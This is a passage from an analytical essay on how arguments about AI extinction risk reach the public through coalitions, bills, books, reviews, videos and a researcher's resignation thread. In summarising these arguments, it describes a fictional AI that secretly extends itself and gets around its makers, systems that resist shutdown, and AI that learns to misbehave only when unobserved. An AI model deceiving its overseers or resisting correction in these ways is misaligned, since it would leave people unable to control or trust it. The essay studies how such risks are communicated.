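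In September 1997, at the final negotiations in Oslo on a treaty to ban landmines, the American government asked for an exception for Korea and a nine-year delay. The slogan of the campaign for the ban was "no exceptions, no reservations, no loopholes". The other governments refused the request, and 122 states signed the treaty that December.

Who could change the demand seems to have mattered most in these cases. The rule that fair trade coffee came from cooperatives was about as easy to check as a ban on mines, but one certifier could drop it. The government had to ask for public comment before changing the organic rules, which helped when enough people were paying attention. No member of the landmine campaign could grant an exception on behalf of the others, and everyone would have noticed an exception because the campaign had a single yes-or-no demand. A few cases with known outcomes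 can only suggest this pattern.

Keeping the demand intact also limited the landmine treaty's membership. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they would leave. A ban on mines can save many lives without the largest armies, but a ban on superintelligence would achieve very little without the United States and China, where the leading developers are. Campaigners against AI risk may therefore face more pressure to compromise than the landmine campaign did.

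### The omnicause

The commentator Leicht worries that a popular movement could drop extinction from its demands and become an "omnicause" that takes up everyone's everyday complaints about AI. As Transformer describes the argument, those complaints would then push extinction risk out of whatever law eventually passes. Demands that rally a crowd, such as a moratorium on data centres, also don't necessarily make good policy. Leicht thinks the field's best assets are the credibility of its experts and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could ruin both.

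Alex McCoy, who builds alliances with the left for the advocacy group Humans First, calls this attitude "anti-politics". Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, McCoy argues, and the organised groups that turn up will shape the result. If the AI safety movement stays away, "its concerns will be left out". McCoy also thinks the movement can't match the industry's money without allies. One network of political committees that supports the industry has reported raising more than $75 million.

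The Stop the AI Race march of March 2026 partly supports both of them. Its narrow demand was that chief executives commit to pausing development if everyone else does. Nobody diluted that demand, but only between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people came. McCoy told Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich technologists won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres might.

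Leicht and McCoy mostly describe different dangers. Leicht fears that concern about extinction risk will suffer inside a coalition, while McCoy worries about how it will fare without one. Because the public already ranks extinction low among its worries about AI, staying out of a coalition looks like the bigger risk for anyone who needs legislation, but less so for someone who expects a few officials and company executives to decide the matter.

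McCoy's case also contains an example of what Leicht fears. McCoy describes the public's everyday grievances as symptoms and the disease as "an unaccountable set of billionaire investors and executives" concentrating power. That concern is real, but it differs from the argument about AI risk, because even a fully accountable government could build a system that nobody can control. People who accepted McCoy's diagnosis might think the problem solved once voters controlled the companies.

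### When allies understand the aim and rank it third

Aims can drift in a coalition even if every member has understood every argument. Suppose that four groups all support four measures, but legislators will pass only two of them. The groups rank the measures like this:

| Group | First choice | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade union | Jobs | Children | Loss of control | Data centres |
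| Parents | Children | Jobs | Loss of control | Data centres |
| Residents near a data centre | Data centres | Jobs | Loss of control | Children |
| AI risk group | Loss of control | Children | Jobs | Data centres |

If each group votes for its top two, jobs and children get three votes each, and loss of control gets one. Three of the four groups ranked the measure on loss of control third, though nobody opposed or misunderstood it. A course on AI risk would save the measure only if it changed how those groups ranked their concerns, and they may have good reasons for their rankings.

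The AI risk group could refuse to stay in the coalition unless the others keep its measure, which works if they need its money, experts or members. It could also ask each group to vote for its top three measures. Jobs and loss of control would then get four votes each, and children would get three.

### What the coalitions of 2026 asked for

The broadest coalition of 2026 formed around the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a list of 33 principles. The institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology, published it on 4 March, after several workshops and a meeting in New Orleans. Hardin (2026), in *“This is What it Means to be Pro-Human” Declares Broad Coalition*, lists individual supporters ranging from Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck on the right to Ralph Nader on the left, and including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The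 declaration's website displays the logos of 42 organisations. They include PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign on extinction risk, as well as the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, and groups representing churches and parents.

The concern about losing control of AI remained after the negotiations. The first section, "Keeping Humans in Charge", contains seven of the 33 principles. One would prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports doing so. Others call for off-switches on powerful systems and rule out designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist shutdown.

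The declaration kept less of the reasoning. Of the five claims in the AI risk argument, it very clearly states the last, that certain actions would help, and its ban on superintelligence more or less assumes the first. It never explains that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend, and it doesn't use the word "extinction". Its principle on shutdown is about systems that people design badly, whereas the argument is that a system may resist shutdown even though nobody designed it to. A reader would learn what to ban but not quite why. That may be enough for a coalition, since the landmine campaign's members didn't need to agree on their reasons either.

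The more serious weakness is that signing commits no one to much. Signatories agree only with "the spirit" of the principles, so a union can sign because of the passages on work and never lobby for the ban on superintelligence. Because there are so many demands, legislators can also adopt the easy ones, such as labels on AI-generated content, and present that as a response to the whole list.

The Future of Life Institute tested the principles in a survey of 1,004 likely voters, described in *New Poll* (2026). The most popular principle was "Humanity must remain in control of AI", with 83 per cent agreeing, followed by protecting children from exploitation, at 77 per cent. This is encouraging for anyone who fears an omnicause. But the survey used pairs of opposing statements, and few people would choose the opposite of human control. It didn't measure how many respondents would accept, for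 example, slower progress in medicine in exchange for that control.

Funding works differently here than in community mediation, where some centres depended on the courts for money. The institute, which is worried about loss of control, coordinated the declaration and is spending up to $8 million on its own advertising campaign in five states. That gives it some power to keep loss of control on the agenda, but it may also give teachers and churches reason to ask whether someone is co-opting them.

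Even so, the institute's own work has broadened. On 9 March it announced a partnership with Florida state agencies on harm from AI companions, which are chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The institute and the agencies planned a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm. This work is useful, but such requests are also the easiest for a state government to grant.

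PauseAI's demand has stayed narrow. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*, from October 2026, reports that the group wants work on artificial general intelligence to stop until there is effective regulation. One volunteer, Laiba Rehman, had put an astrophysics degree on hold because she thought AI might cause human extinction within two years. She helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The demand's weak point is the word "effective", which a government could easily stretch, as egg producers did with "outdoors".

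Other protesters covered in the same article have more immediate grievances: companies cutting jobs, AI developers using artists' and writers' work without permission, and data centres consuming as much electricity as some countries. Most of them never set out to warn about extinction, so they haven't diluted anyone's message about it.

The British group Pull The Plug writes in its *About Us* that it wants to end "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI" and to "take back control" from a few American companies. This can sound like a warning about losing control of AI, but it refers to control by companies, and the page doesn't mention AI escaping human control. The group asks the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and to carry out whatever they decide. An assembly might vote for a halt to superintelligence or for better pay and fewer data centres.

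### From demands to bills

Neither the declaration nor the statement that launched it mentions a bill, but some of the signatories had already backed legislation, some of which concerned loss of control. SAG-AFTRA supports the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and likeness but doesn't address loss of control. In 2024 the union also urged California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely.

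Newsom vetoed SB 1047 after heavy lobbying by technology companies. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. One of its sponsors was the Californian affiliate of the Economic Security Project, which later signed the declaration. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These risks include a model evading its developer's control, but the law drops SB 1047's requirement for a shutdown capability.

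The text still described the danger, but the remedy shrank mostly to disclosure under pressure from companies and a governor, not from a union with other priorities. This is slight evidence against Leicht's prediction, although both bills came mainly from people who already prioritized catastrophic risk.

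## Books on AI risk for general readers

The Pro-Human declaration lists 33 principles but doesn't explain why a machine might resist being switched off. A book has room to explain this. Books do well on breadth and depth in Vaughan's model, and a commercial publisher can sell them to people who would never take a course or start on the Sequences. If any format can bring the whole argument to a large audience, a trade book should.

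Far more people hear about a book than read it. At 275 words a page and 250 words a minute, a 256-page book takes nearly five hours to read, while a review takes five minutes and a title takes a second or two. If 100,000 people read the book and another 5 million see its author only in a short clip, 98 per cent of the audience knows only the clip. Judging how well a book transmits an argument therefore requires looking at how reviewers, interviewers and politicians interpret it, as well as at the book itself.

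### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's book in July 2014. He argued that once machines reach human-level intelligence, a machine that greatly exceeds people in almost every field will probably follow surprisingly quickly. Whatever its final goal, such a machine would tend to protect itself, keep the goal unchanged, improve its own thinking and acquire resources. People would therefore have to work out how to control the first superintelligence before building it. Bostrom thought this would be very hard, because most goals have consequences that nobody foresees when turning them into code.

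In August 2014 the book ranked seventeenth on *The New York Times*'s list of best-selling science books, a respectable position for a 352-page philosophy book from a university press. But its influence came more from who read it. Elon Musk made headlines that month by agreeing that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Bill Gates recommended the book, and Sam Altman, who co-founded OpenAI in 2015, wrote that year that it was the best thing he had read on the risks of AI.

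Many people who have never read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* know its argument through his example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI turns the Earth, and then much of space, into paperclips and the means of making them. Bostrom had already used the example in a 2003 paper. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz turned it into a popular browser game in which the player is the AI.

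The paperclip story conveys clearly that a machine needs no malice to destroy humanity, but it also suggests that the danger comes from a stupid order and that a sensible one would be safe. Yudkowsky, who also used paperclips in early discussions, has complained about this reading. In his version, the developers want something other than paperclips but fail to instil that goal, and the machine ends up valuing tiny shapes that happen to look like paperclips. The popular version leaves out the second of the five claims, that developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend.

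Bostrom's book gives another example, an AI that turns the Earth into computer hardware to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics. This example is harder to misread because the goal is sensible, but it is also less funny and far less well known.

### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares published their book on 16 September 2025. The first part sets out the general argument:

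1. Humans dominate other species through intelligence, and machines can become more intelligent than humans.
2. Modern AI is "grown, not crafted". Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and can't read its aims off the numbers or correct a bad tendency by editing a line of code.
3. Systems that pursue goals persistently do better at hard tasks, so training for competence also produces goal-seeking.
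4. The resulting goals are very unlikely to match human values.
5. A superintelligence with other goals would not care about people but would want the resources they live on.
6. Humanity would lose the conflict. A chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish, a leading chess program, without being able to predict its moves, and the authors think the same applies here.

The second part tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI that secretly extends itself and gets around its makers. Yudkowsky and Soares offer it as one way extinction could happen, without claiming to know the actual route. The third part explains why they expect engineers to fail. They compare launching a superintelligence to launching a space probe, which has to work the first time because nobody can reach it to repair it. They conclude that countries should agree to halt large-scale development of general AI, possibly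 with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

The book therefore makes all five claims in the yardstick and includes an important condition. The authors predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques" and with anything like today's understanding.

A companion website adds material for each chapter, much of it answering objections, and an annotated draft treaty published when the book came out. MIRI also kept its free essay *The Problem* online, explaining that the book "is long and costs money". Putting the answers to objections on a website kept the book short, but a reader who has a doubt partway through has to know about the website and take the trouble to visit it.

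### The campaign and the bestseller list

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2025) described the book as a way to raise an alarm, not to make money. Producing and promoting it had cost far more than it earned. Supporters encouraged one another to order early, since advance orders count towards a book's first week of sales. At one point before publication, there were about 5,000 advance orders.

The authors also collected endorsements from the economist Ben Bernanke, the actor Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, among others. *New Endorsements for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post written before the book came out, expresses surprise that so many scientists and academics would publicly support a book with such an "unapologetically blunt title".

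On *The New York Times* lists dated 5 October 2025, the book was seventh for print and electronic non-fiction combined and eighth for hardcover non-fiction. The post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* credits "a large part of this community" with trying very hard to bring this about, and MIRI (2026) acknowledged that the book might never have made the list without such help. The ranking therefore partly measures how well existing supporters could organise their own purchases. It also ranks the book only against that week's competitors, so it is a poor guide to how many copies people bought, let alone finished.

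The interviews reached many more people. According to MIRI's December newsletter (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares appeared on CNN, NPR, *The Ezra Klein Show* and *Making Sense*, among others, with a combined audience in the millions. The video channel AI in Context presented the Sable story and the core arguments, and the animation studio Rational Animations made a film inspired by chapter 10. By June 2026 the book was available in seven other languages, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

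For 2026, MIRI planned to write less and help other people explain superintelligence to their own audiences. This extends the book's reach, but it relies on people MIRI doesn't control to retell its argument, which Vaughan had warned against. MIRI also wrote in its fundraising appeal that it wanted to hire someone to measure which arguments were working.

### What reviewers passed on

Reviewers are the first link in the chain after the book itself, and some of them had no previous stake in the subject. Williams (2026), in *Book review*, wrote for an environmental blog. Linß (2026), in *Maschine gegen Mensch*, reviewed the German edition for the news agency KNA, and the physician Huntington (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reviewed it for the journal *Family Medicine*. Steven Levy covered it for *Wired*, and the magazine The Argument did so in The Argument's *If someone builds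 it, will everyone die?*

Three more reviews come from people closer to the field. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, wrote for *Asterisk*, a magazine linked to effective altruism. LessWrong carried a long *Book Review*, and the EA Forum carried *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. (IABIED is the usual abbreviation of the book's title.)

The table shows how each reviewer summarizes or judges the argument. The numbers refer to its five claims: AI may exceed human abilities (1), developers can't reliably set its goals (2), it would resist correction (3), the result could be extinction (4), and certain actions would lower the risk (5).

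| Review | What the summary or verdict gets across | What it garbles, leaves out or disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Williams | Makers of a "grown" AI can't know or control what it wants (2); a superintelligence would kill everyone (1, 4); people must stop it (5) | Garbles the reason it would take resources; barely mentions resistance to correction (3); disputes the certainty |
| Linß | AI slips out of control and wipes out humanity (1, 3, 4); the authors want development to stop (5) | The text under the headline turns the halt into "more regulation" |
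| Huntington | AI that develops better AI leads to superintelligence and existential risk (1, 4); the book calls for action (5) | Says the book doesn't address current AI, although claim 2 depends on how developers train it |
| The Argument | Companies are trying to build AI that surpasses humans at everything, and success would end life on Earth (1, 4) | The opening summary leaves out the reasons (2, 3) |
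| Levy | Software might kill everyone (4); the authors propose ways to prevent it (5) | Disputes both, and finds the remedies even less likely than the disaster |
| Collier | Developers grow AI systems and don't craft them (2) | Disputes what follows from this |
| LessWrong's *Book Review* | Superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone (1, 4) | Would add "probably" |
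| *I enjoyed most of IABIED* | The basic case that AI may end up with the wrong goals (2) | Disputes the thesis and the recommendations (5) |

The claim about extinction is conveyed almost every time. The claim about goals is conveyed better than one might expect, helped by the phrase "grown, not crafted", which Williams repeats and explains well. The claim about resistance to correction is conveyed worst of the three.

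Williams is the most useful case, as a careful reader with no background in the field. The book explained machine learning "in ways I hadn't entirely grasped", and the review relays that explanation accurately, but it misunderstands why a superintelligence would take the Earth's resources. Williams asks why a machine should share the drive of "American capitalism" to consume as much as possible. The book's argument doesn't depend on such a drive, since it holds that more resources help with almost any goal. A reader can reasonably doubt that reasoning, but Williams objects to a different argument.

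The other complaint in the review is ordinary disagreement. Yudkowsky and Soares are proud of having avoided words such as "maybe", and Williams thinks they should have used them. Williams understood the message but was unconvinced. Most of the hostile reviews in major outlets were similar. Ian Leslie in *The Observer* doubted that superintelligence was imminent or would probably kill everyone, Gary Marcus in *The Times Literary Supplement* thought the situation was worrying but much less so than Yudkowsky and Soares suggested, and Adam Becker in *The Atlantic* found no scientific case for their claims. These verdicts don't prove that the critics followed every step of the argument, but none of the objections relies on the misreading that AI would hate people. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, went further and identified the particular questions in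 dispute, as one hopes a critic of a long text will.

It isn't always clear whether a critic has misread a book or disagrees with it. Collier argued that growing AI systems might make them safer, because developers train them on human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. Duncan Sabien, who works for MIRI, replied in the EA Forum discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that Collier had got basic facts about the book "loudly, loudly wrong". Sabien said that both the book and the online material for chapters 2 to 4 answered Collier's argument. If so, Collier missed the answer, but the objection is still serious, and a critic may read an answer and find it weak. Sabien's reply also relied heavily on the online material, which few buyers of the book are likely to study.

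*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (IABIED) simplified its argument for general readers, which disappointed some sympathetic readers. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, on the EA Forum, came from a reader who had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods would fail, and didn't find it. Collier thought the book more accessible than the authors' earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". By contrast, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* called the first two parts the best available explanation for a general audience. Reviewers also disagreed about whether the book was readable. Williams found it brisk and entertaining, while Transformer's *Book Review* called it "a chore to read".

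### The title as a message

The title has six words, close to the most that Arnold thought thousands of people could share. It states the fourth claim and strongly implies the fifth, since avoiding the outcome means not building "it". The word "anyone" includes a reader's own country or favourite company, so the title also implies that winning the race wouldn't help. The title doesn't explain why everyone would die, and someone who hasn't seen the subtitle may not know what "it" is.

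People often get the title slightly wrong, with little effect on its meaning. The caption to Linß's review has "everybody dies", and the introduction to an article by Soares (2026), in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, has "Everyone Will Die". By Arnold's standard, the title degrades gracefully in this respect.

Harvard Law School's *A Conversation with Nate Soares* (2026), an event notice, omits the thesis's condition about current techniques and states flatly that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligent AI. That version implies that safety research is pointless, because no amount of it could ever make superintelligence safe. The publisher's page, Penguin's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls superintelligence "a global suicide bomb" and raises the question of whether it would want to wipe out humanity, but leaves the answer to the book.

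In September 2026, Soares restored the condition missing from the title, writing that with anything like current techniques "the most likely outcome" is that everyone dies. This is milder and more exact than the title. The full claim is too long for a title, but an interviewer with a minute to spare can ask for it.

The title's bluntness also affects who picks up the book. Williams found it so hyperbolic that it "immediately ruled it out", and left a free copy unread until respected acquaintances kept recommending it. Others presumably bought the book because of the title. One reader's reaction can't establish which group is larger, but it shows that a memorable message can still deter people from reading the longer text it advertises.

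### Did allies' hedging kill the momentum?

A commenter on the EA Forum blamed the book's allies for wasting its opportunity. The commenter had received nine emails about AI safety in one week, averaging 2,699 words, and thought the field had no idea how to talk to people with a few minutes to spare. The commenter considered the title a rare exception that "could have changed the game", but said the community "killed all the momentum with our desire to be precise and calibrated". In the commenter's account, allies explained that things weren't so simple and that many scenarios turned out well, so the public concluded that the subject was complicated and probably less worrying than it had seemed. The commenter wanted everyone to join in raising the alarm first and add the qualifications once people were paying attention.

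Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, made a similar complaint from outside the community. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had written that there was perhaps a 20 per cent chance that, within a year, misaligned AI would make normal life impossible, for instance by killing or enslaving people or starting a major war. Wennerberg thought "dry qualifiers" obscured the threat, but also criticised an Anthropic researcher who had stated the danger of extinction bluntly but in the tone of "a fun little factoid". On this account, removing the caveats wouldn't be enough, because part of the trouble is that people describe a catastrophe without sounding as if they mean it.

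Many allies who seemed to be softening the message didn't fully agree with it. *I enjoyed most of IABIED* recommends the book to lay readers, although the reviewer was "not persuaded of the book's thesis" and thought it ignored crucial counterarguments. In the discussion of MIRI's fundraiser, one critic accepted that superintelligence would be hard to make safe but considered "everyone dies" a much narrower claim. The critic's alternatives included an AI that wins and then strikes a deal with humanity, and one that cares about nothing and remains a tool. Sabien saw no conflict between the two claims and stood by both. But someone who accepts only the first can't honestly repeat the book's title, and should tell readers accurately what they do believe.

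Frightening people first and qualifying later would also be risky, because the field depends on its experts' credibility and newcomers would eventually learn that many of those experts had never believed the slogan. Still, the commenter has a point about length. "There may be a one in five chance that this kills us, and that is far too high" is accurate, alarming and short, and allies who dispute the title could say it without 2,699 words of explanation.

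The commenter offered no evidence that momentum had died, or that hedging was the cause. Soares himself wrote in September 2026 that a weaker version of the view, that a rush to superintelligence carries at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction, had "gone mainstream" among AI researchers. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the page that accompanies the AI in Context video, shows that an ally can publicise the message while hedging it. The page turns the book's title into a question and lists critiques by Carlsmith and MacAskill alongside further reading from the book's authors.

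### Politicians, audiences and recruits

Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI didn't name them. The clearest public case is Brad Sherman, a Democratic congressman from California, who held up a copy at a hearing in January 2026. The following month he announced a bill on keeping AI controllable and referred to the book in the announcement.

Congressman Brad Sherman badly garbles the argument. In a UCLA commencement speech published by his office, he said the authors argue that AI will become "self-aware and self-directed" and find humanity annoying, but their argument requires neither. The authors want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, whereas Sherman's bill would fund research on a "small box" that sits on top of an AI and prevents self-awareness, ambition and a survival instinct. If having almost any goal leads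 an AI to resist shutdown, there may be no separate survival instinct for the box to remove. The book probably helped to put the subject on Sherman's agenda, but he took from it something close to the film plot that advocates of slow channels feared.

Senator Bernie Sanders has come much closer to the book's remedy. In February 2026 he met Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers, who briefed him on superintelligence. On 3 September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a regulator has set safety rules, and direct the United States to seek international agreements, according to his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The meeting may have influenced him more than the book did, and he was already a critic of the technology industry.

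The one survey of an audience comes from an event at the Harvard Science Center on 11 March 2026, where Soares spoke. He opened with a story about mad scientists who breed extremely intelligent razor crabs and plan to put them in charge of factories and weapons, according to The Tech's *Nate Soares makes the case against artificial superintelligence* (2026). Kestin and Soares asked attendees the same questions before and after the event and matched the answers of 89 people (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk was 70 per cent, and 96 per cent called it a priority.

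These figures are remarkably high, but the audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and answered immediately afterwards. The survey's authors, Soares and Greg Kestin, had both been on stage, Soares as the speaker and Kestin in conversation with him. A high estimate also does not show that people understood the reasons. Someone could leave with an estimate of 70 per cent and Sherman's version of the argument in mind. Asking attendees why an AI might resist correction, and asking again six months later, would have shown how much of the argument they retained.

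People who entered the field because of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are even harder to find. The large surveys of how people came to effective altruism and AI safety took place before the book was published in September 2025. Recruits may also take years to start working in the field after reading a book, as Hobbhahn did after *Superintelligence*, and this one has been out for little more than a year.

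## Short messages to a mass public, 2023 to 2026

Most people who have heard of AI risk have seen a sentence in the news, a video or a post about it, but haven't read a book on it. In 2023 Karnofsky wrote an essay about which ideas were worth spreading this way and which might do harm when heard alone. He thought practically anyone could help, even on Facebook and Twitter, but he thought a good communicator should leave people able to defend a reasonable position in a detailed discussion, which is much harder than getting them to repeat a few words.

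### What Karnofsky expected to go wrong

Karnofsky imagined someone trying to persuade a friend that AI could become enormously powerful within their lifetimes, and that building it carelessly would be dangerous. The speaker starts with AI's power, because a friend who doesn't believe in that has no reason to care about the danger. The claim about power is also easier to understand. The friend accepts it, misses the warning, and rushes to make sure that the right country or company builds powerful AI first. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several significant cases, though he gave no examples. He worried most about national security officials, because he thought governments were preoccupied with staying ahead of other countries.

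Karnofsky was also wary of telling people that AI is dangerous without telling them how. People who hear that AI is dangerous may infer that it is powerful, which can start the same race. People who don't understand the danger well may also relax too soon. In his example, AI systems cause a few alarming incidents and developers train them to stop. The incidents become rarer and the public concludes that developers have solved the problem, but the systems have only learned to misbehave when nobody can catch them. He compared this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on drugs because he hid his drug use well.

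The ideas he did want people to spread included these:

- An AI with the wrong goals could harm the people who built it along with everyone else.
- An AI may behave well only while people can catch it, so reassuring test results can mislead.
- Developers should show that a system is safe before they release it.
- Companies may have to act against their commercial interests.
- The world isn't ready for what is coming.

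The point that AI could kill its builders too matters most for preventing a race, because it means nobody gains by building such a system first. Of the five claims in the AI risk argument, Karnofsky feared messages that contained only the first (AI may exceed human abilities) or only the fourth (the result could be extinction). He most wanted people to understand the second and third, about goals and resistance to correction.

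One reader complained that the essay relied on five or ten earlier posts for its explanations, and that those posts relied on others. The reader thought that either the ideas needed many thousands of words or the amount of required reading was keeping critics away. If the ideas do need that many words, short messages can hardly meet Karnofsky's standard.

### An article and a sentence

*TIME* published Yudkowsky's article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* on 29 March 2023. He argued that nobody knows how to make an AI care about people, and that an AI that doesn't care could kill everyone without hating anyone. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, enforced by governments willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

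Yudkowsky's article contained most of the argument, but the airstrike became its best-known detail. The next day, a Fox News reporter at a White House briefing quoted his prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and drew laughter. Yudkowsky was proposing that states enforce an international agreement, but someone who had heard only about the airstrike could easily think he advocated attacks on companies.

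Two months later the Center for AI Safety tried the opposite approach with its *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories agree that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The organisation said that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it hoped a short statement would help.

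Brevity also protected the message, because a journalist could print the whole sentence. People who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did, and their companies kept competing to build more powerful systems. The sentence is evidently compatible with the race that worried Karnofsky, since it leaves out why AI might cause extinction and what anyone should do about it.

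Even a text this short can turn into a stronger claim. *Superintelligent AI*, the home page of the campaign group ControlAI, has the headline "Top experts say AI poses an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The headline compares risks, whereas the signatories of 2023 compared priorities. Someone might give two dangers equal priority while thinking one of them much less likely, for example because the less likely one gets far less attention. If the headline derives from the statement, the distortion happened in a single step, with the original one click away. ControlAI also proposes a remedy that is not in the statement, a ban on developing superintelligence.

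### Paying for videos

By 2026 organisations that had once preferred long texts were training people to make short videos. The Frame Fellowship, a residential programme in San Francisco, ran from January to March. Its founder reports in *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety* that 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content. These drew an estimated 7 million views in eight weeks, an average of about 27,000 each. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) carried a report on a Berkeley event where creators who usually covered romance novels, climate change or tech tips learned how to warn people that AI could wipe out humanity.

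Plz Don't Kill Us, a month-long bootcamp for nearly 60 creators partly funded by MIRI, followed in July. The journalist Celia Ford describes it in a Transformer article of the same name. The creators lived rent-free at Lighthaven, the rationalists' conference centre in Berkeley, and had to post a video of at least 15 seconds every day or leave. The videos could be about anything, provided they weren't cruel or carelessly misinformed. The organisers kept telling the fellows that they didn't have to mention AI, and hoped that some of them would become popular, stay friendly and be willing to help later.

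This policy accepts a lot of departure from the message in exchange for trust. The most viewed video in the bootcamp's feed was a joke about a best friend and an ex-boyfriend. The clearest success on an AI topic was about data centres' use of water, not extinction. Avisha NessAiver, already an experienced science communicator, made a TikTok debunking false claims about that water use. It got more than 6 million views and over 800,000 likes, while an influential essay on the same subject had 452 likes. NessAiver added nuance in a second video.

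Although the organisers had given up control of the content, Ford watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one arguing against extinction risk. One organiser, Ronny Fernandez, said he would have encouraged such a video, but admitted that fellows who thought the organisers were cool had an incentive to agree with them. So the conclusion spread reliably, but it is harder to tell whether the reasons spread with it, because a month of living with believers might produce agreement even if the fellows didn't understand the arguments.

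CJ the X, a video essayist who mentored the fellows, made the most useful criticism. CJ thought that without a moral argument, such as one about billionaires or traditional families, the programme could reach only people who already agreed with its founders. CJ told them, "You need to be losing control of the narrative". This is the reverse of high-fidelity transmission, and CJ doubted that people so attached to being right would follow the advice.

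Funders have tried to include fidelity in their calculations. Chen and Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, proposed this measure, which they divide by a channel's cost:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience × fidelity × alignment

"Audience" measures how influential the viewers are, and "alignment" measures how closely the message matches what the funder wants to say. "Fidelity" covers both how well a video conveys its message and how important that message is. The fidelity scale uses the videos of Robert Miles, the best-known maker of AI safety videos, as its reference point. If a funder would trade five minutes of another video for one minute of an average Miles video, the other video scores 0.2.

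A 15-minute video that costs $100,000 and has a million views, with people watching a third of it on average, would get 50 viewer-minutes per dollar. If the audience is four times as valuable as a random one and the other factors are 1, the adjusted figure is 200, within the 150 to 300 that Chen and Abramovitch found for good channels. If fidelity is 0.1, the figure drops to 20, slightly below the 24 they calculated for a Super Bowl advert. They expected fidelity scores to range from 0.01 to 10, so the choice of score can change the result a thousandfold, and it depends on a funder's preferences, not on any test of what viewers learned.

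Even the measurable parts were disputed. One creator replied that his short videos had about ten times the viewing time that Chen and Abramovitch had counted, at a third of the cost. By his calculation, they delivered 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not 18. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* accepts parts of the framework but asks for further criteria. An organisation that makes such videos guessed that an hour of watching was worth between a three-hundredth and a third as much as an hour spent reading its website, a range so wide that it is hard to say whether video is worth the money.

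In November 2026 MIRI also launched donotaccept.ai, an advertising campaign against superintelligence, and planned to show its video in cinemas. In *rcc's Shortform*, the LessWrong user rcc (2026) liked the idea of an emotional appeal but objected that the advert never defined superintelligence or linked it to extinction. rcc thought viewers would come away agreeing that extinction is bad, which they already believed, and guessed that many would also confuse superintelligence with President Trump's use of "Super Intelligence" as a name for AI. Another user thought the advert was fine because plenty of people already distrusted AI companies and were familiar with the idea that AI might kill them.

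### Jacob Coxon's thread

The largest test so far began on the evening of 8 September 2026. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked on pretraining (the first and longest stage of training a model), resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Together they have about 340 words:

1. OpenAI and Anthropic are racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".
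2. AI systems will soon be superhuman, able to hack anything and to acquire power and resources.
3. The people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and are franker about this in private.
4. Many at OpenAI haven't taken in what is at stake. Anthropic's staff have, but they think nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore get there first.
5. No private company should take such a gamble.
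6. American companies could agree to pace their work. Preventing a global race may require costly measures, such as a temporary ban on improving AI models' capabilities.
7. Researchers should consider demanding different conditions.

By 13 September the opening post had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the technology blogger paddo (2026). Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had reached 6 million views, and Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 about 1 million. A view means only that X displayed the post, and one person can account for several. The 169 million views are for the opening post alone, which has 39 words and mentions neither extinction nor a remedy. How many people read on to the sixth post is unknown.

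The table applies the yardstick to the thread and to earlier short messages.

| Message | AI may exceed human abilities | Developers can't reliably set its goals | It would resist correction | Extinction | Something would help |
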